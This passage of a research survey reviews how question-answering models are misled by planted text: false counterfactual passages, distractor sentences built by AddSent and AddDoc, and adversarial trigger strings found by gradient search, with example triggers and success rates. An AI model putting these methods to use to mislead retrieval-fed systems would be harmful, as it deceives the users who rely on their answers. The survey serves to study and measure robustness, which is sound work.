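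But models don't always follow a passage just because it is coherent. For *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) took about 1,000 multiple-choice questions from a school science test and had a language model write a passage of several paragraphs supporting a wrong option for each. For a question about why a tree branch floats on water, the passage describes iron-like compounds in wood and shipbuilders who used magnetized timber, and the expected answer is "Wood is magnetic". The prompt included an instruction to use only the information in the passage.

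GPT-4o chose the false answer given in the passage 47.5% of the time. People did so 95% of the time on a sample of the questions, so the passages were clear enough. Without a passage, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original questions correctly. Ming and colleagues describe the difference as a sharp decline, but 96.3% is the share of true answers and 47.5% is the share of false ones. A model that ignored every passage would score close to zero on the second measure.

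The low score may partly reflect the format, since the multiple-choice questions include the factually true answer as an option and cover familiar school science. Larger models were not reliably more faithful to the passage, and sampling answers with some randomness helped only slightly. All 18 models date from September 2024 or earlier.

### Newer models and newer events

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) separated the effect of a false passage from the effect of not knowing the answer. It used 3,629 questions about news events, about half from before the tested models' training data ended and half from after. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages of similar length and style: one that supports the true answer, one that supports a false answer and one that supports neither. For example, when the question is whom Joe Biden nominated as health secretary in December 2020,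 the true answer is Xavier Becerra and the false passage names Julian Castro.

Each model first answered without a passage. The table shows how often it gave the false answer once it had the passage, for the older events only. The ordinary prompt told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed correct if they disagreed. The prompt for the last column also warned that the passage may be deliberately misleading and that the model's own knowledge takes precedence.

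| Model | Answer not known | Answer known | Answer known, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 94.0% | 74.1% | 53.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.8% | 70.0% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.6% | 63.2% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.4% | 33.1% | 12.9% |
| o4-mini | 53.8% | 21.9% | 13.8% |

The first column isn't very worrying, since a model that can't answer on its own has little basis for rejecting a fluent news story. The second column shows a fault, because these models had just given the right answer without help and were then prompted for what they believed. The warning reduced this fault while changing accuracy on true passages by less than one percentage point.

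The two OpenAI reasoning-capable models, GPT-5.1 and o4-mini, resisted the false passages best, but only on questions they could answer from memory. On events after their training data ended, GPT-5.1 gave the false answer 92.0% of the time and o4-mini 80.5%. "Known" is a rough label, because it rests on a single answer per question. Gemini wrote the passages and graded the responses, and nobody checked the grades by hand, although GPT-5.1 agreed with 92% of them in a sample of 200.

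A somewhat newer model, GPT-5.2, seems to have the same weakness. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports a result from a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues, in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that called for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a highly plausible passage contradicted that knowledge.

The effect seems much smaller when the task is only to restate the input. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) had models turn structured facts about Czech and Slovak subjects, some true and some altered, into text. When the language model Kimi K3 rated the texts on a five-point scale, those based on altered facts scored only 0.05 points lower than those based on true facts. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, the gap was three to four times larger but still small. The study used local subjects because models are less likely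 to have learned about them, so many of the altered facts may not have conflicted with anything the models remembered.

None of these studies reports how the strongest models of autumn 2026 respond to false passages.

### Checking that the passage caused the answer

Kehelella and Dutta (2026), in *COFFEQA*, explain why a model that gives the altered passage's answer may not have gotten it from the passage. They wanted altered passages for distillation (training a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher"), not for a test, and they needed a way to throw out the bad ones.

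GPT-4o-mini first proposes a new answer of the same type as the old one, then edits the passage as little as possible to support it. The teacher then has to pass two checks. Answer agreement is the F1 score between the teacher's answer and the new answer. The second check, the contextual loss ratio, compares how surprising the new answer is to the teacher with and without the passage:

CLR = loss(new answer | question, altered passage) / loss(new answer | question alone)

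The loss is low when the teacher assigns an answer a high probability. A ratio near 1 means the passage made almost no difference, and a ratio near 0 means it made a large difference.

The Germany question, with invented numbers, shows why agreement isn't enough. Suppose the new answer is "Austria-Hungary", which the United States also fought. The teacher might give it a probability of 50% from the question alone and 60% with the altered passage. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, the ratio of the loss with the passage to the loss without it is 0.51/0.69, or 0.74. If the new answer is instead "Taiwan", and the passage raises its probability from 0.01% to 60%, the ratio is 0.51/9.21, or 0.06. The teacher gives the intended answer both times, so agreement is perfect, but only the second passage was responsible for the answer.

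Kehelella and Dutta divide the ratio by the agreement score (plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero) and in their main setup keep passages for which the result is 0.3 or less. "Taiwan" would pass and "Austria-Hungary" would fail. Student models trained on a mix of original and filtered altered passages generally did better than those trained on the same number of originals. With T5, average F1 rose from 66.4 to 69.3. Filtering also generally gave larger gains than using all the altered passages.

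The ratio shows that the passage affected the answer, but not that the teacher understood it. A jumble of words that repeats "Taiwan" could make that answer more probable too. The filter would also be a poor way to build a test, because it discards the passages the teacher fails to follow, which are the ones a tester most wants to find.

Qwen2.5 7B, one of the teachers, had an exact match of 83.9% on ordinary SQuAD passages and 79.4% on altered ones. On TriviaQA, its score fell from 73.5% to 31.5%. The paper doesn't explain why the drop was larger on TriviaQA, but trivia answers are the kind of facts a language model is likely to have memorized.

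### Reporting the passage or telling the truth

Researchers disagree about what a model should do with a false passage, and they score answers accordingly. FaithEval marks "Wood is magnetic" correct because it follows the passage. FutureBench marks the passage's answer, "Julian Castro", wrong even when the prompt tells the model to put the passage first. A model that always followed the passage would get full marks on FaithEval's false passages and none on FutureBench's.

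Models should arguably follow the passage, because people supply passages when the model's memory may be out of date or when the answer is in a private document the model has never seen. A false passage and a recent one can also be indistinguishable to the model, since both contradict what it learned. Longpre and colleagues agreed that models should follow the passage in ordinary swaps. But they also suggested that T5's resistance to nonsensical swaps might protect it against misinformation, so even in their work the right behaviour depended on the passage.

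The argument for having a model prefer its own knowledge to the passage is that search systems sometimes return pages that are wrong or deliberately misleading, and most users want to know what is true. FutureBench probably understates the errors this preference would cause. Most facts about a past event don't change, so the test contains few questions where the model's memory was once right but is now outdated, and a model that preferred its own knowledge would do worst on those questions.

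The instruction can settle which behaviour is correct, and it has a large effect on the results. Lai and Huang gave o4-mini the same false passages about 902 recent events under different prompts:

| Instruction to o4-mini | Gave the false answer |
|---|---|
| Weigh the passage, preferring your own knowledge if it seems wrong | 69.0% |
| The passage may be misleading, so trust your own knowledge first | 75.2% |
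| Use both, and answer what you believe | 82.3% |
| Check the passage, then answer mainly from it or abstain | 95.6% |
| Use only the passage | 96.6% |
| Prefer the passage when the two conflict | 97.3% |

The difference was greater for older events, which o4-mini knew more about. Changing the prompt from "answer what you believe" to "check the passage, then answer mainly from it" raised o4-mini's share of false answers from 33.9% to 87.0%, and GPT-5.1's from 42.7% to 74.8%. A developer might add the checking prompt as a safeguard, but it also includes a rule to favor the passage over memory. The prompts differ in other wording too, so that rule may not account for the whole increase.

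The checking prompt also cut GPT-5.1's accuracy on true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because the model abstained more often. Some of those abstentions may have been reasonable, because an automatic check confirmed that each true passage contained the answer but not that the passage supported it. Under the ordinary prompt, a model could fill any gap from memory.

The percentage of passages a model follows therefore means little without knowing what the model was told to do. GPT-4o was told to use only the passage and did so less than half the time, while GPT-5.1 was asked what it believed and abandoned a third of its correct answers for the passage's. These are opposite faults, and fixing one can worsen the other. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* that methods for making models more factual can make them overconfident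 in what they remember and less faithful to the passage.

A third possibility is to give the passage's answer and add that it looks wrong. Most of these tests don't allow this because they ask only for a short answer. Lai and Huang allowed for it on 31 questions where o4-mini could recall the correct answer but had given the passage's false one under the checking prompt. They asked it to state what it recalled, compare that with the passage and then answer. It still gave the false answer in 27 cases, and its responses didn't mention the conflict.

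Testers can also avoid the dispute by using accurate passages. *ParamMute* (2025) introduced CoFaithfulQA, a benchmark of questions where the passage is right and conflicts with the model's own answer, so following the passage and telling the truth require the same response. The paper's method for suppressing a model's memory improved faithfulness by an average of 54.63% on ConFiQA, a benchmark of counterfactual passages, but by only 6.17% on CoFaithfulQA. A method may therefore improve faithfulness much more on false passages than on accurate ones. Some developers leave out the disputed questions. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a model intended partly for legal work, uses 3,900 FaithEval questions whose passages lack the answer or contradict each other, but none with counterfactual passages, such as those about magnetic wood.

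## Added sentences that look relevant but do not answer the question

Distractors leave the original answer in place, so they avoid the dispute over false passages. The best-known method for writing them is AddSent, which Jia and Liang built for SQuAD.

### From a question to a distractor

One SQuAD question is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" AddSent turns it into a distractor in four steps:

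1. Alter the question. A program swaps nouns and adjectives for their opposites, and names and numbers for similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. Invent an answer. The program assigns the real answer to one of 26 types and looks up a fake answer that Jia and Liang picked for that type. Any person becomes "Jeff Dean", for example. The answer here fits only the general type for proper nouns, so the fake answer is "Central Park".
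3. Turn both into a statement. About 50 grammar rules produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Repair and filter. Five online workers each edit the sentence, and three others throw out versions that are ungrammatical or that conflict with the real answer.

The first step keeps the recorded answer correct, because a fact about NBC's foreign distribution can't answer a question about ABC's domestic distribution. If the program finds no word to change, it leaves the example as it is.

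Up to five sentences survive for each question. AddSent adds each one in turn to the end of the passage, runs the model, and keeps whichever sentence produces the worst answer. A simpler version, AddOneSent, adds one surviving sentence at random. It needs no access to the model, and every model gets the same test.

### One distractor or the worst of five

Jia and Liang ran both versions on 1,000 SQuAD questions. These are the F1 scores, with the models' scores averaged over all sixteen:

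| | Original | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| Humans | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

People lost 13 points under AddSent, mostly because it takes the worst of several attempts, so the loss alone does not show that the distractors are unfair. If each of five sentences fools a reader 30% of the time, and the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Even a 4% rate of careless slips grows to 18%. Jia and Liang likewise note that five groups of people reading the same unaltered passage would fairly often produce at least one mistake. AddOneSent is therefore the better comparison, and people lost only 3.4 points under it.

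One random distractor lowered the models' F1 by 38%. By the same arithmetic, taking the worst of five independent attempts at that rate would lower it by about 91%, but AddSent lowered it by 52%. This calculation is rough, since it treats lost F1 as a failure rate and some questions had fewer than five distractors, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the models' failures were concentrated on particular questions. For people, the calculation predicts a loss of 17% and the actual loss was 14%, which is about what scattered mistakes would produce.

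### What the models did when they failed

Jia and Liang analyzed four of the models in detail. When a distractor turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the model's new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. For people, the figure was 27.3%, so most human errors were unrelated to the distractor. Nearly all the distractors were valid, meaning they did not answer the question. In 100 failures by one model, Jia and Liang found only one added sentence that could count as an answer, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

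The questions that models still answered correctly suggest that they rely on matching words. Models were more likely to answer correctly despite the distractor if the question repeated a phrase from the original passage. In 41.5% of one BiDAF version's successes, the question shared four consecutive words with the passage, compared with 21.0% of its failures. Models also did better on short questions. A distractor made by changing one word of a short question can have almost no words in common with it, unlike one made from a long question. When asked how Kenya curbs corruption, and given the extra sentence "Tanzania is curbing corruption", a model answered "corruption".

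Later encoder models did better but still lost a lot. Ye and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model that scored 92.2 F1 on SQuAD and 68.0 on the adversarial set. On 276 questions with at least four valid distractors each, it resisted all of them only about half the time. (Attributions computed on the original question predicted which half a question would fall into with about 70% accuracy.)

### Questions that need two facts

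A reader can answer some HotpotQA questions from one paragraph, although they are supposed to need facts from two, which would make them a harder test of reading. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a particular nature reserve protects. One paragraph links the reserve to bonobos, and another gives the bonobo's former name, the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs supplied is about an animal, so a reader can find the answer without knowing anything about the reserve.

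In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) measured how common this is. They trained a BERT model that reads each paragraph separately and takes its answer from the paragraph that looks most likely to contain one. Although the model can't combine two paragraphs, it scored 67.1 F1, compared with 69.8 for the best published system. Graduate students also answered 200 "bridge" questions, where the first fact identifies what the second is about. They scored 87.4 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 with one of the two necessary paragraphs missing.

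Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand and found that only 27 needed both facts. Another 35 could be answered from one paragraph because the irrelevant paragraphs were too weak to distract from the answer. In 26 more, part of the question was redundant. For example, one question describes a company's founder at length, but the company had only one founder.

This shows that HotpotQA allows a shortcut, but not that a model which reads all ten paragraphs takes it. Jiang and Bansal (2019) tested that in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* with a method called AddDoc. In one example, the question asks where a singer's former employer has its headquarters. The first paragraph names the employer, Tata Consultancy Services, and the second places its headquarters in Mumbai. AddDoc copies the second paragraph, changes "Mumbai" to "Delhi", and replaces the company's name with a title drawn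 at random from the dataset. The result is a paragraph about "Valencia Street Circuit Limited", an Indian technology company with headquarters in Delhi. A model that only looks for a headquarters now finds both Mumbai and Delhi, and needs the employer's name from the first paragraph to tell which is correct.

Adding four distracting paragraphs for each original paragraph that contained the answer lowered a standard model's exact-match score from 42.3% to 26.7%. The score of a version also trained to mark the sentences supporting its answer fell less, from 43.1% to 34.0%. The extra training probably helped because it rewarded the model for finding the first fact as well as the second.

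### Plausible distractors for language models

In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) tested AddDoc on two Llama 2 models and Mixtral 8x7B, and it lowered none of their scores. The F1 score of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 rose slightly, from 50.3 to 51.7.

They then built distractors with a false chain of facts that nearly fits the question. In their example, the question is how many people can sit in the arena where a hockey team, the Lewiston Maineiacs, played its home games. The program splits this into two smaller questions and replaces "home" with "playoff". GPT-4 then writes two linked paragraphs, one placing the team's playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena and the other giving that arena 4,500 seats. Both paragraphs can be true without affecting the right answer, but a model that overlooks the word "home" will answer 4,500.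 The fake paragraphs replace irrelevant ones, so the input doesn't get longer.

| Model | F1, original | F1, with plausible distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 45.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 67.7 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 |
| Longformer, trained on HotpotQA | 82.1 | 62.2 |

The table combines results for questions with two fake paragraphs and questions with four. Four lowered scores more, taking GPT-3.5 from 78.5 to 43.1. GPT-4's score dropped the least. On a separate sample of 250 questions, it lost 7 points with two fake paragraphs and 14 with four, even though it had written the paragraphs itself. Telling Llama 2 to ignore irrelevant information didn't help, and taking a majority vote over several sampled answers helped only a little.

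One possible reason these worked when AddDoc failed is that AddDoc's random title leaves the new paragraph unconnected to the rest of the question, and language models can detect this. Bhuiya and colleagues tested this by comparing fake paragraphs that formed a chain with ones that didn't. The chains hurt performance more for the two Llama models and Mixtral, though the difference was only 3 to 4 points for Mixtral and the larger Llama. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse without the chain. The chain is therefore at most part of the explanation.

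*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for the idea that names matter. Distractors that closely resembled the problem lowered the accuracy of five models on mathematics and especially on analogies, but not on a task where the names in the question identified the right chain of facts. However, Bhuiya and colleagues found that changing a name generally reduced performance about as much as changing an ordinary word like "home", so a distinctive name doesn't always protect models from distractors.

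The human check in Bhuiya and colleagues' study is weaker than they suggest. Five people answered 49 multiple-choice questions, seeing only the relevant lines from the real and fake paragraphs. Their average accuracy was 70.6%. Bhuiya and colleagues prefer a pooled score of 84.6%, which counts a question as correct when most participants chose the right answer, and they conclude that the distractors are not an issue for humans. The study had no comparison group without distractors, so it can't show how many of the errors the fake paragraphs caused. Some participants also described the task as "a bit tricky". The separate check for contradictions is more convincing. The team found none in 100 examples with changed names and 13, which they discarded, in the 132 examples with other changes.

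### Models that reason before answering

A model that works through a question step by step might be expected to notice that "playoff" isn't "home". The evidence so far doesn't show much protection. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven reasoning models from 2025 on eleven tasks, adding either a random document or a distractor that a language model had written for the particular question. These are some of the scores on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several facts:

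| Model | No distractor | Random document | Written distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score without distractors but lost 50 points with them, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 13. A high score without distractors was therefore a poor predictor of robustness here. The effect of distractors also varies between datasets. On SealQA, a set of search questions, the written distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by less than 2 points.

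The drop of up to 80% that Lee and colleagues highlight should be treated with more caution. It comes from the smallest DeepSeek model and is calculated with a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can greatly reduce. That model's score on one tool-use task fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of its eleven scores falls by 45%.

Some of the distractors may also be invalid. Lee and colleagues describe a filter that removed distractors which helped a model solve the problem, but this does not ensure that the recorded answer stays correct. A written distractor that contradicts the real evidence would create a conflict between two sources instead of testing attention. Invalid distractors probably can't explain the whole effect, because all the models faced the same distractors and gpt-oss-120b still scored 64.3.

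Comparing models with and without reasoning gives a similar result. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points, and models that reason by default lost about as much as models that can't reason. The reasoning models were more accurate overall, so the same loss was a smaller share of their score. An economics exam also differs from a reading comprehension test.

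Lee and colleagues found that, with distractors present, accuracy fell as the models' reasoning got longer. The longer reasoning may have caused the errors, but harder questions could also produce both long reasoning and wrong answers. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that, for one small model on mathematics problems with images, going from one written distractor to four added 623 words to the average response. Of those added words, 89% were in sentences that mentioned a distractor.

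These results don't cover the strongest models of autumn 2026. The newest named models in the reading tests are from 2025, and those models differ too much from one another to extrapolate from.

### Training against distractors

The obvious remedy is to put distractors in the training data. Jia and Liang did this with BiDAF, using the raw sentences from the first three steps of AddSent. BiDAF's F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, almost as high as its score on unaltered passages.

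Jia and Liang then changed the test slightly, using a new list of fake answers, with "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean", and putting the distractor at the start of the passage instead of the end. The retrained model scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original model. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject certain names. Because they made both changes at once, it isn't clear which mattered more.

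Min and colleagues' experiment gives a stronger reason to distrust such gains. They replaced HotpotQA's irrelevant paragraphs with ones chosen to mislead their single-paragraph model, and its F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. After retraining on paragraphs chosen the same way, its F1 recovered to 60.1, but its F1 on the original paragraphs fell to 59.1. The model reads one paragraph at a time, so it can't have recovered by learning to join facts from two paragraphs and must have learned to use other cues.

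Jiang and Bansal tried to prevent one such cue. AddDoc's random titles would otherwise appear nowhere else in the input, and a model could learn to skip any paragraph whose title is never mentioned again, so they added a second paragraph containing each fake title. Training on AddDoc raised exact match on AddDoc from 26.7% to 37.7% for the standard model, and from 34.0% to 44.7% for the model that marks its evidence. Both models were tested on the same kind of distractor they were trained on, so these scores don't show whether the improvement would carry over to other kinds.

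Unanswerable questions are a different sort of training material, and their effect does carry over to some extent. To reject one, a model has to look for the detail that doesn't fit the passage. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, compared models trained on SQuAD 1.1 with models trained on SQuAD 2.0, the version that includes such questions. They tested both with distractors like those of AddOneSent, on questions that did have answers:

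| F1 with a distractor | Trained on SQuAD 1.1 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | SQuAD 2.0, abstaining not allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.8 | 55.2 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 70.5 | 58.0 | 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 68.6 | 58.9 | 75.8 |

Models trained with unanswerable questions scored worse, but many of their new errors were abstentions. On about a fifth of the questions, RoBERTa answered correctly without the distractor and abstained with it. When Tran and colleagues did not let the models abstain, the SQuAD 2.0 models beat the others by 5 to 7 points. They also did better on four of five other datasets, all except HotpotQA.

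Tran and colleagues call this "hidden robustness", but a deployed system could rarely use it, because ruling out abstentions only makes sense if someone already knows that the passage contains an answer.

Tran and colleagues also found a weakness that the training had probably introduced. They added a sentence that nearly repeats the question but puts "not" before an adjective. For a question about which choice people typically leave independent, they added that the "base64 choice is typically left not independent". F1 fell by 57 to 61 points, mostly because the models abstained. They suggest that the models find the sentence most like the question and use it alone to decide whether an answer exists. If so, the training taught the models to check that sentence carefully but neglect the rest of the passage.

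A recent language model also improved only modestly on reading tasks. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B by reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for picking out the useful information in its reasoning. With written distractors, its average over the eleven tasks rose from 24.6 to 33.4, but its MuSiQue score rose only from 17.5 to 20.5, and its scores on the two other question-answering sets rose by 3 to 4 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data lowered the average to 16.7.

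### Could a search system return the distractor?

Many deployed systems give search results to a model, so the model's input normally includes irrelevant text. Ye and colleagues therefore argue that distractors are realistic. One HotpotQA question asks what government position was held by the actress who played a certain film role. Their model ignored the film and relied on the mention of a woman in government. When they added a sentence about Hillary Clinton's years as secretary of state, the model gave that position as its answer. The added sentence is true, and they argue that a search could easily have retrieved it with another document.

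That defence is convincing for the Clinton sentence but not for all of their distractors. Another is "Michael Jordan was voted the IFFHS best NBA player in 1992." The IFFHS compiles football statistics, so no reliable page would contain this. AddSent's sentences are often stranger, including one claiming that an Alaskan archipelago consists almost entirely of hamsters. Their position is also odd, because a search system returns separate documents, whereas AddSent adds its sentence to the end of a paragraph on the same subject, where a reader would expect it to be relevant.

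Bhuiya and colleagues' paragraphs are in between. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to invent everything in them, so no search would find those exact facts. But real articles can cause the same kind of confusion. An article could easily mention that a team played its playoff games in a different arena, and a search about the team would likely return it.

A test built from real text can still be unrealistic if the tester picks the most misleading passages. The paragraphs that reduced Min and colleagues' model to 46.8 F1 were all real openings of Wikipedia articles. A search program found the fifty most similar to the question, and Min and colleagues kept the eight that their model rated most likely to contain the answer. A real search engine ranks pages by relevance without checking which ones will mislead the reader, but it favours pages that share words with the question, so it will return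 more distractors than a random selection would.

*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) comes closer to normal use by mixing the passage that contains the answer with Wikipedia passages retrieved by a standard keyword search, which are on topic but lack the answer. For comparison, it also uses random Wikipedia passages and meaningless filler. The damage isn't proportional to the share of on-topic passages, and the paper separately measures how much the first 10% of them cause, which is one passage in a system that retrieves ten at a time.

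## Nonsense text inserted to force an answer

Besides distractor sentences, Jia and Liang tested strings of words that mean nothing together. Their AddAny method adds ten words to a passage, grammatical or not, chosen by a new search for each question. It cut the average F1 of four models from 75.7 to 6.7. Wallace, Feng and colleagues instead looked for single strings that would work on hundreds of unrelated passages, which makes it easier to work out why the models fail (*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, 2019).

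### Ten words for one passage

AddAny starts with ten random words from a list of 1,000 common words and goes through the positions in random order. At each position, it tries 20 random common words and every word in the question, and keeps the word that lowers the model's expected F1 the most. If the question is which city Tesla moved to in 1880, the candidates include "Tesla", "city" and "move". The search makes up to six passes, adding four starting strings after the third, and stops once the model's top answer shares no word with the recorded answer.

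Expected F1 is the average F1 of all the answers the model considers, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the model gives the correct answer, "Prague", 70% and "Chicago" 30%, for an expected F1 of 0.7. A word that shifts these to 60% and 40% lowers expected F1 to 0.6, which counts as progress even though the model still answers "Prague". The F1 of the top answer alone would not show this progress, because it stays at 1 until the top answer changes. AddAny therefore needs the model's probabilities, which AddSent does not, and it can query the model thousands of times for one question.

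A variant, AddCommon, runs the same search without the question's words. In the table, an ensemble is a group of trained copies whose predictions are combined, and Match-LSTM is another model that marks spans. The last column gives the range of F1 scores when the search targeted one of the other three models.

| Model | Original | AddAny | AddCommon | AddAny, aimed at another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
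| Match-LSTM | 71.4 | 7.6 | 38.9 | 44.9–58.4 |
| Match-LSTM ensemble | 75.4 | 11.7 | 51.0 | 51.1–60.5 |
| BiDAF | 75.5 | 4.8 | 41.7 | 25.0–57.1 |
| BiDAF ensemble | 80.0 | 2.7 | 52.6 | 46.4–60.9 |

AddCommon left the average at 46.1, so more than half of the drop under AddAny depended on the question's words. But adding ten common words still lowered the average by about 30 points, which vocabulary shared with the question can hardly explain.

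The strings that AddAny inserts seem to leave the correct answer unchanged. Jia and Liang checked 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures and found none in which the added words contradicted the answer. They didn't test people on AddAny, because its search needs too many queries.

The results in the last column are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to learn about reading from these failures. AddAny strings aimed at one model left the others with an average F1 of 51.0, so only about a third of the drop in F1 carried over. AddSent's sentences carried over much better, leaving F1 between 31.6 and 40.3 on models they weren't aimed at. Much of AddAny's success probably comes from peculiarities of the one trained model it targets.

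### One string for every passage

Wallace and colleagues removed one source of such peculiarities by requiring the same string to work on every passage, so it couldn't depend on the details of any one. They fixed a target answer inside the string and used a search to choose the words around it. For "when" questions the target was "january 2014", and one trigger was "; its time about january 2014 when may did british".

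The search looks for the trigger t that minimizes the average loss over many passages p and questions q of one type:

t* = arg min E[ L(ỹ, f(t + p, q)) ]

Here f is the model, ỹ is the target answer, and L is a loss that is low when the model gives high probability to its answer starting at the target's first word and ending at the target's last word.

Trying every combination of words would take far too long, so the search uses the model's gradient, ∇L, which shows how a small change in the numbers representing a word would change the loss. For each word e′ in the vocabulary, it estimates the change in loss from replacing the current word e with e′ as (e′ − e) · ∇L. With invented numbers, if e is (0.2, 0.1), e′ is (0.9, −0.1) and the gradient is (−1, 2), the estimate is −0.7 − 0.4 = −1.1. This is an estimated fall in the loss, which makes e′ a promising replacement. The estimate is rough,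 so the search takes the 20 best candidates for each position, measures their real loss on a batch of examples and continues with the five best strings.

Wallace and colleagues built the triggers from 2,000 held-out SQuAD training examples, then put the triggers at the front of passages in the development set. They counted a success only if the model's answer matched the target exactly. These are the success rates on BiDAF, in percent. For the last column, they replaced the target and kept the other words.

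| Question | Target alone | Full trigger | Trigger with a new target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6 | 31.6 | 44.5 |
| Who | 13.8 | 48.3 | 40.8 |
| When | 28.6 | 44.0 | 45.3 |
| Where | 16.9 | 46.7 | 49.2 |

Even with only "january 2014" at the front of the passage, BiDAF gave that answer to more than a quarter of the "when" questions. Adding the words found by search raised that share by about 15 points.

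This matters for judging whether triggers transfer to other models. Wallace and colleagues tried them on QANet, which has a different design, and on two altered versions of BiDAF. One uses ELMo, which represents each word according to its context, and the other reads words letter by letter. The success rates of the target alone are in brackets:

| Question | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with letters |
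|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 14.2 (3.2) | 49.7 (12.9) | 20.6 (0.0) |
| Who | 21.9 (14.5) | 4.2 (1.0) | 15.4 (10.4) |
| When | 20.8 (19.2) | 31.4 (26.5) | 18.0 (7.7) |
| Where | 9.4 (5.4) | 5.9 (0.6) | 9.4 (0.2) |

Wallace and colleagues somewhat overstate their results when they write that the triggers "readily transfer". On QANet, the "when" trigger did barely better than the date alone. Building the triggers on two copies of BiDAF at once helped in seven of the nine "who", "when" and "where" comparisons, but the new "when" trigger did worse on the ELMo model (24.8%) than the date alone.

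The 72% figure for "why" questions in the paper's abstract comes from the ELMo model, after the team had shortened the trigger by querying that same model to find which words to drop. On BiDAF, the model used in the original search, the rate was 31.6%.

### What the triggers exploit

Wallace and colleagues ran several experiments to find out why the triggers work, and these are the best argument for the method.

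The simplest change was to swap the target answer. Replacing "january 2014" with "April 2015" in the same trigger worked equally well, as did replacing "new york" with "los angeles". The search hadn't optimized the surrounding words for the new answers, so the triggers must work with dates or places in general.

They also moved the triggers to the end of the passage, shuffled the words around the target ten times, and built replacement triggers from words that commonly appear near answers. To find those words, they took the four words on each side of every answer and computed their pointwise mutual information with the question type:

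PMI = log [ p(word, type) / (p(word) × p(type)) ]

This is high when a word appears near one type of answer more often than its overall frequency would predict. They drew words at random from the top ten, made 20 triggers for each question type and kept the best. The table shows success rates on BiDAF, using the triggers built on two copies of it:

| Question | At the front | At the end | Shuffled, average | Shuffled, best | Common neighbours |
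|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6 | 37.4 | 1.7 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Who | 34.4 | 13.5 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 25.5 |
| When | 39.4 | 13.9 | 21.2 | 38.0 | 29.1 |
| Where | 42.9 | 31.6 | 34.8 | 40.8 | 19.9 |

The trigger's position matters a lot for some question types. The "who" and "when" triggers lost more than 60% of their effect when placed at the end of the passage, while the "why" trigger became slightly more effective. Word order within the trigger is crucial for "why" but much less important for "where".

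Some trigger words often appear near real answers. "Because" is the word most strongly associated with the text before "why" answers, and "since" is near the top for "when". But the second "when" trigger also contains "bani" and "evergreen", which never appear near a "when" answer. Triggers built from words that often appear near answers did no better than the date alone on "when" questions and only slightly better than the place name alone on "where" questions. Wallace and colleagues conclude that simple word associations can't fully explain the triggers.

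That test is somewhat unfair for "why" and "when" questions, because it arranges the words at random and the shuffling experiment shows that order matters. It is more convincing for "where" questions, for which the searched words succeeded 34.8% of the time even in random order, compared with 19.9% for the best string of common neighbours.

In one experiment, they cut every question down to its question word, so that "When was the battle?" became "When?", and added the triggers. The attack's success rate on BiDAF rose to 100% for "who", "when" and "where", and to 96% for "why".

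This suggests answer-type matching, a shortcut in which the model looks for text of the kind the question word calls for. "When?" indicates only that the answer should be a time. Every passage in this test already had a real answer to its "when" question, yet BiDAF chose "january 2014" every time. With the full question, the trigger's success rate drops back to roughly 40%. The other words in the question evidently help, probably because some of them also appear near the real answer. BiDAF therefore seems to combine two cues, the type of answer and the overlap in wording, and to choose the trigger's answer when the overlap is weak or missing.

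The 100% isn't strictly an error rate, though, because "When?" has no single correct answer if a passage contains several dates. Wallace and colleagues also don't report how often the model would choose the bare target with the shortened questions. If "january 2014" alone came close to 100%, the result would still support type matching but would be little evidence that the searched words matter.

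### Does a failure on nonsense reveal anything about reading?

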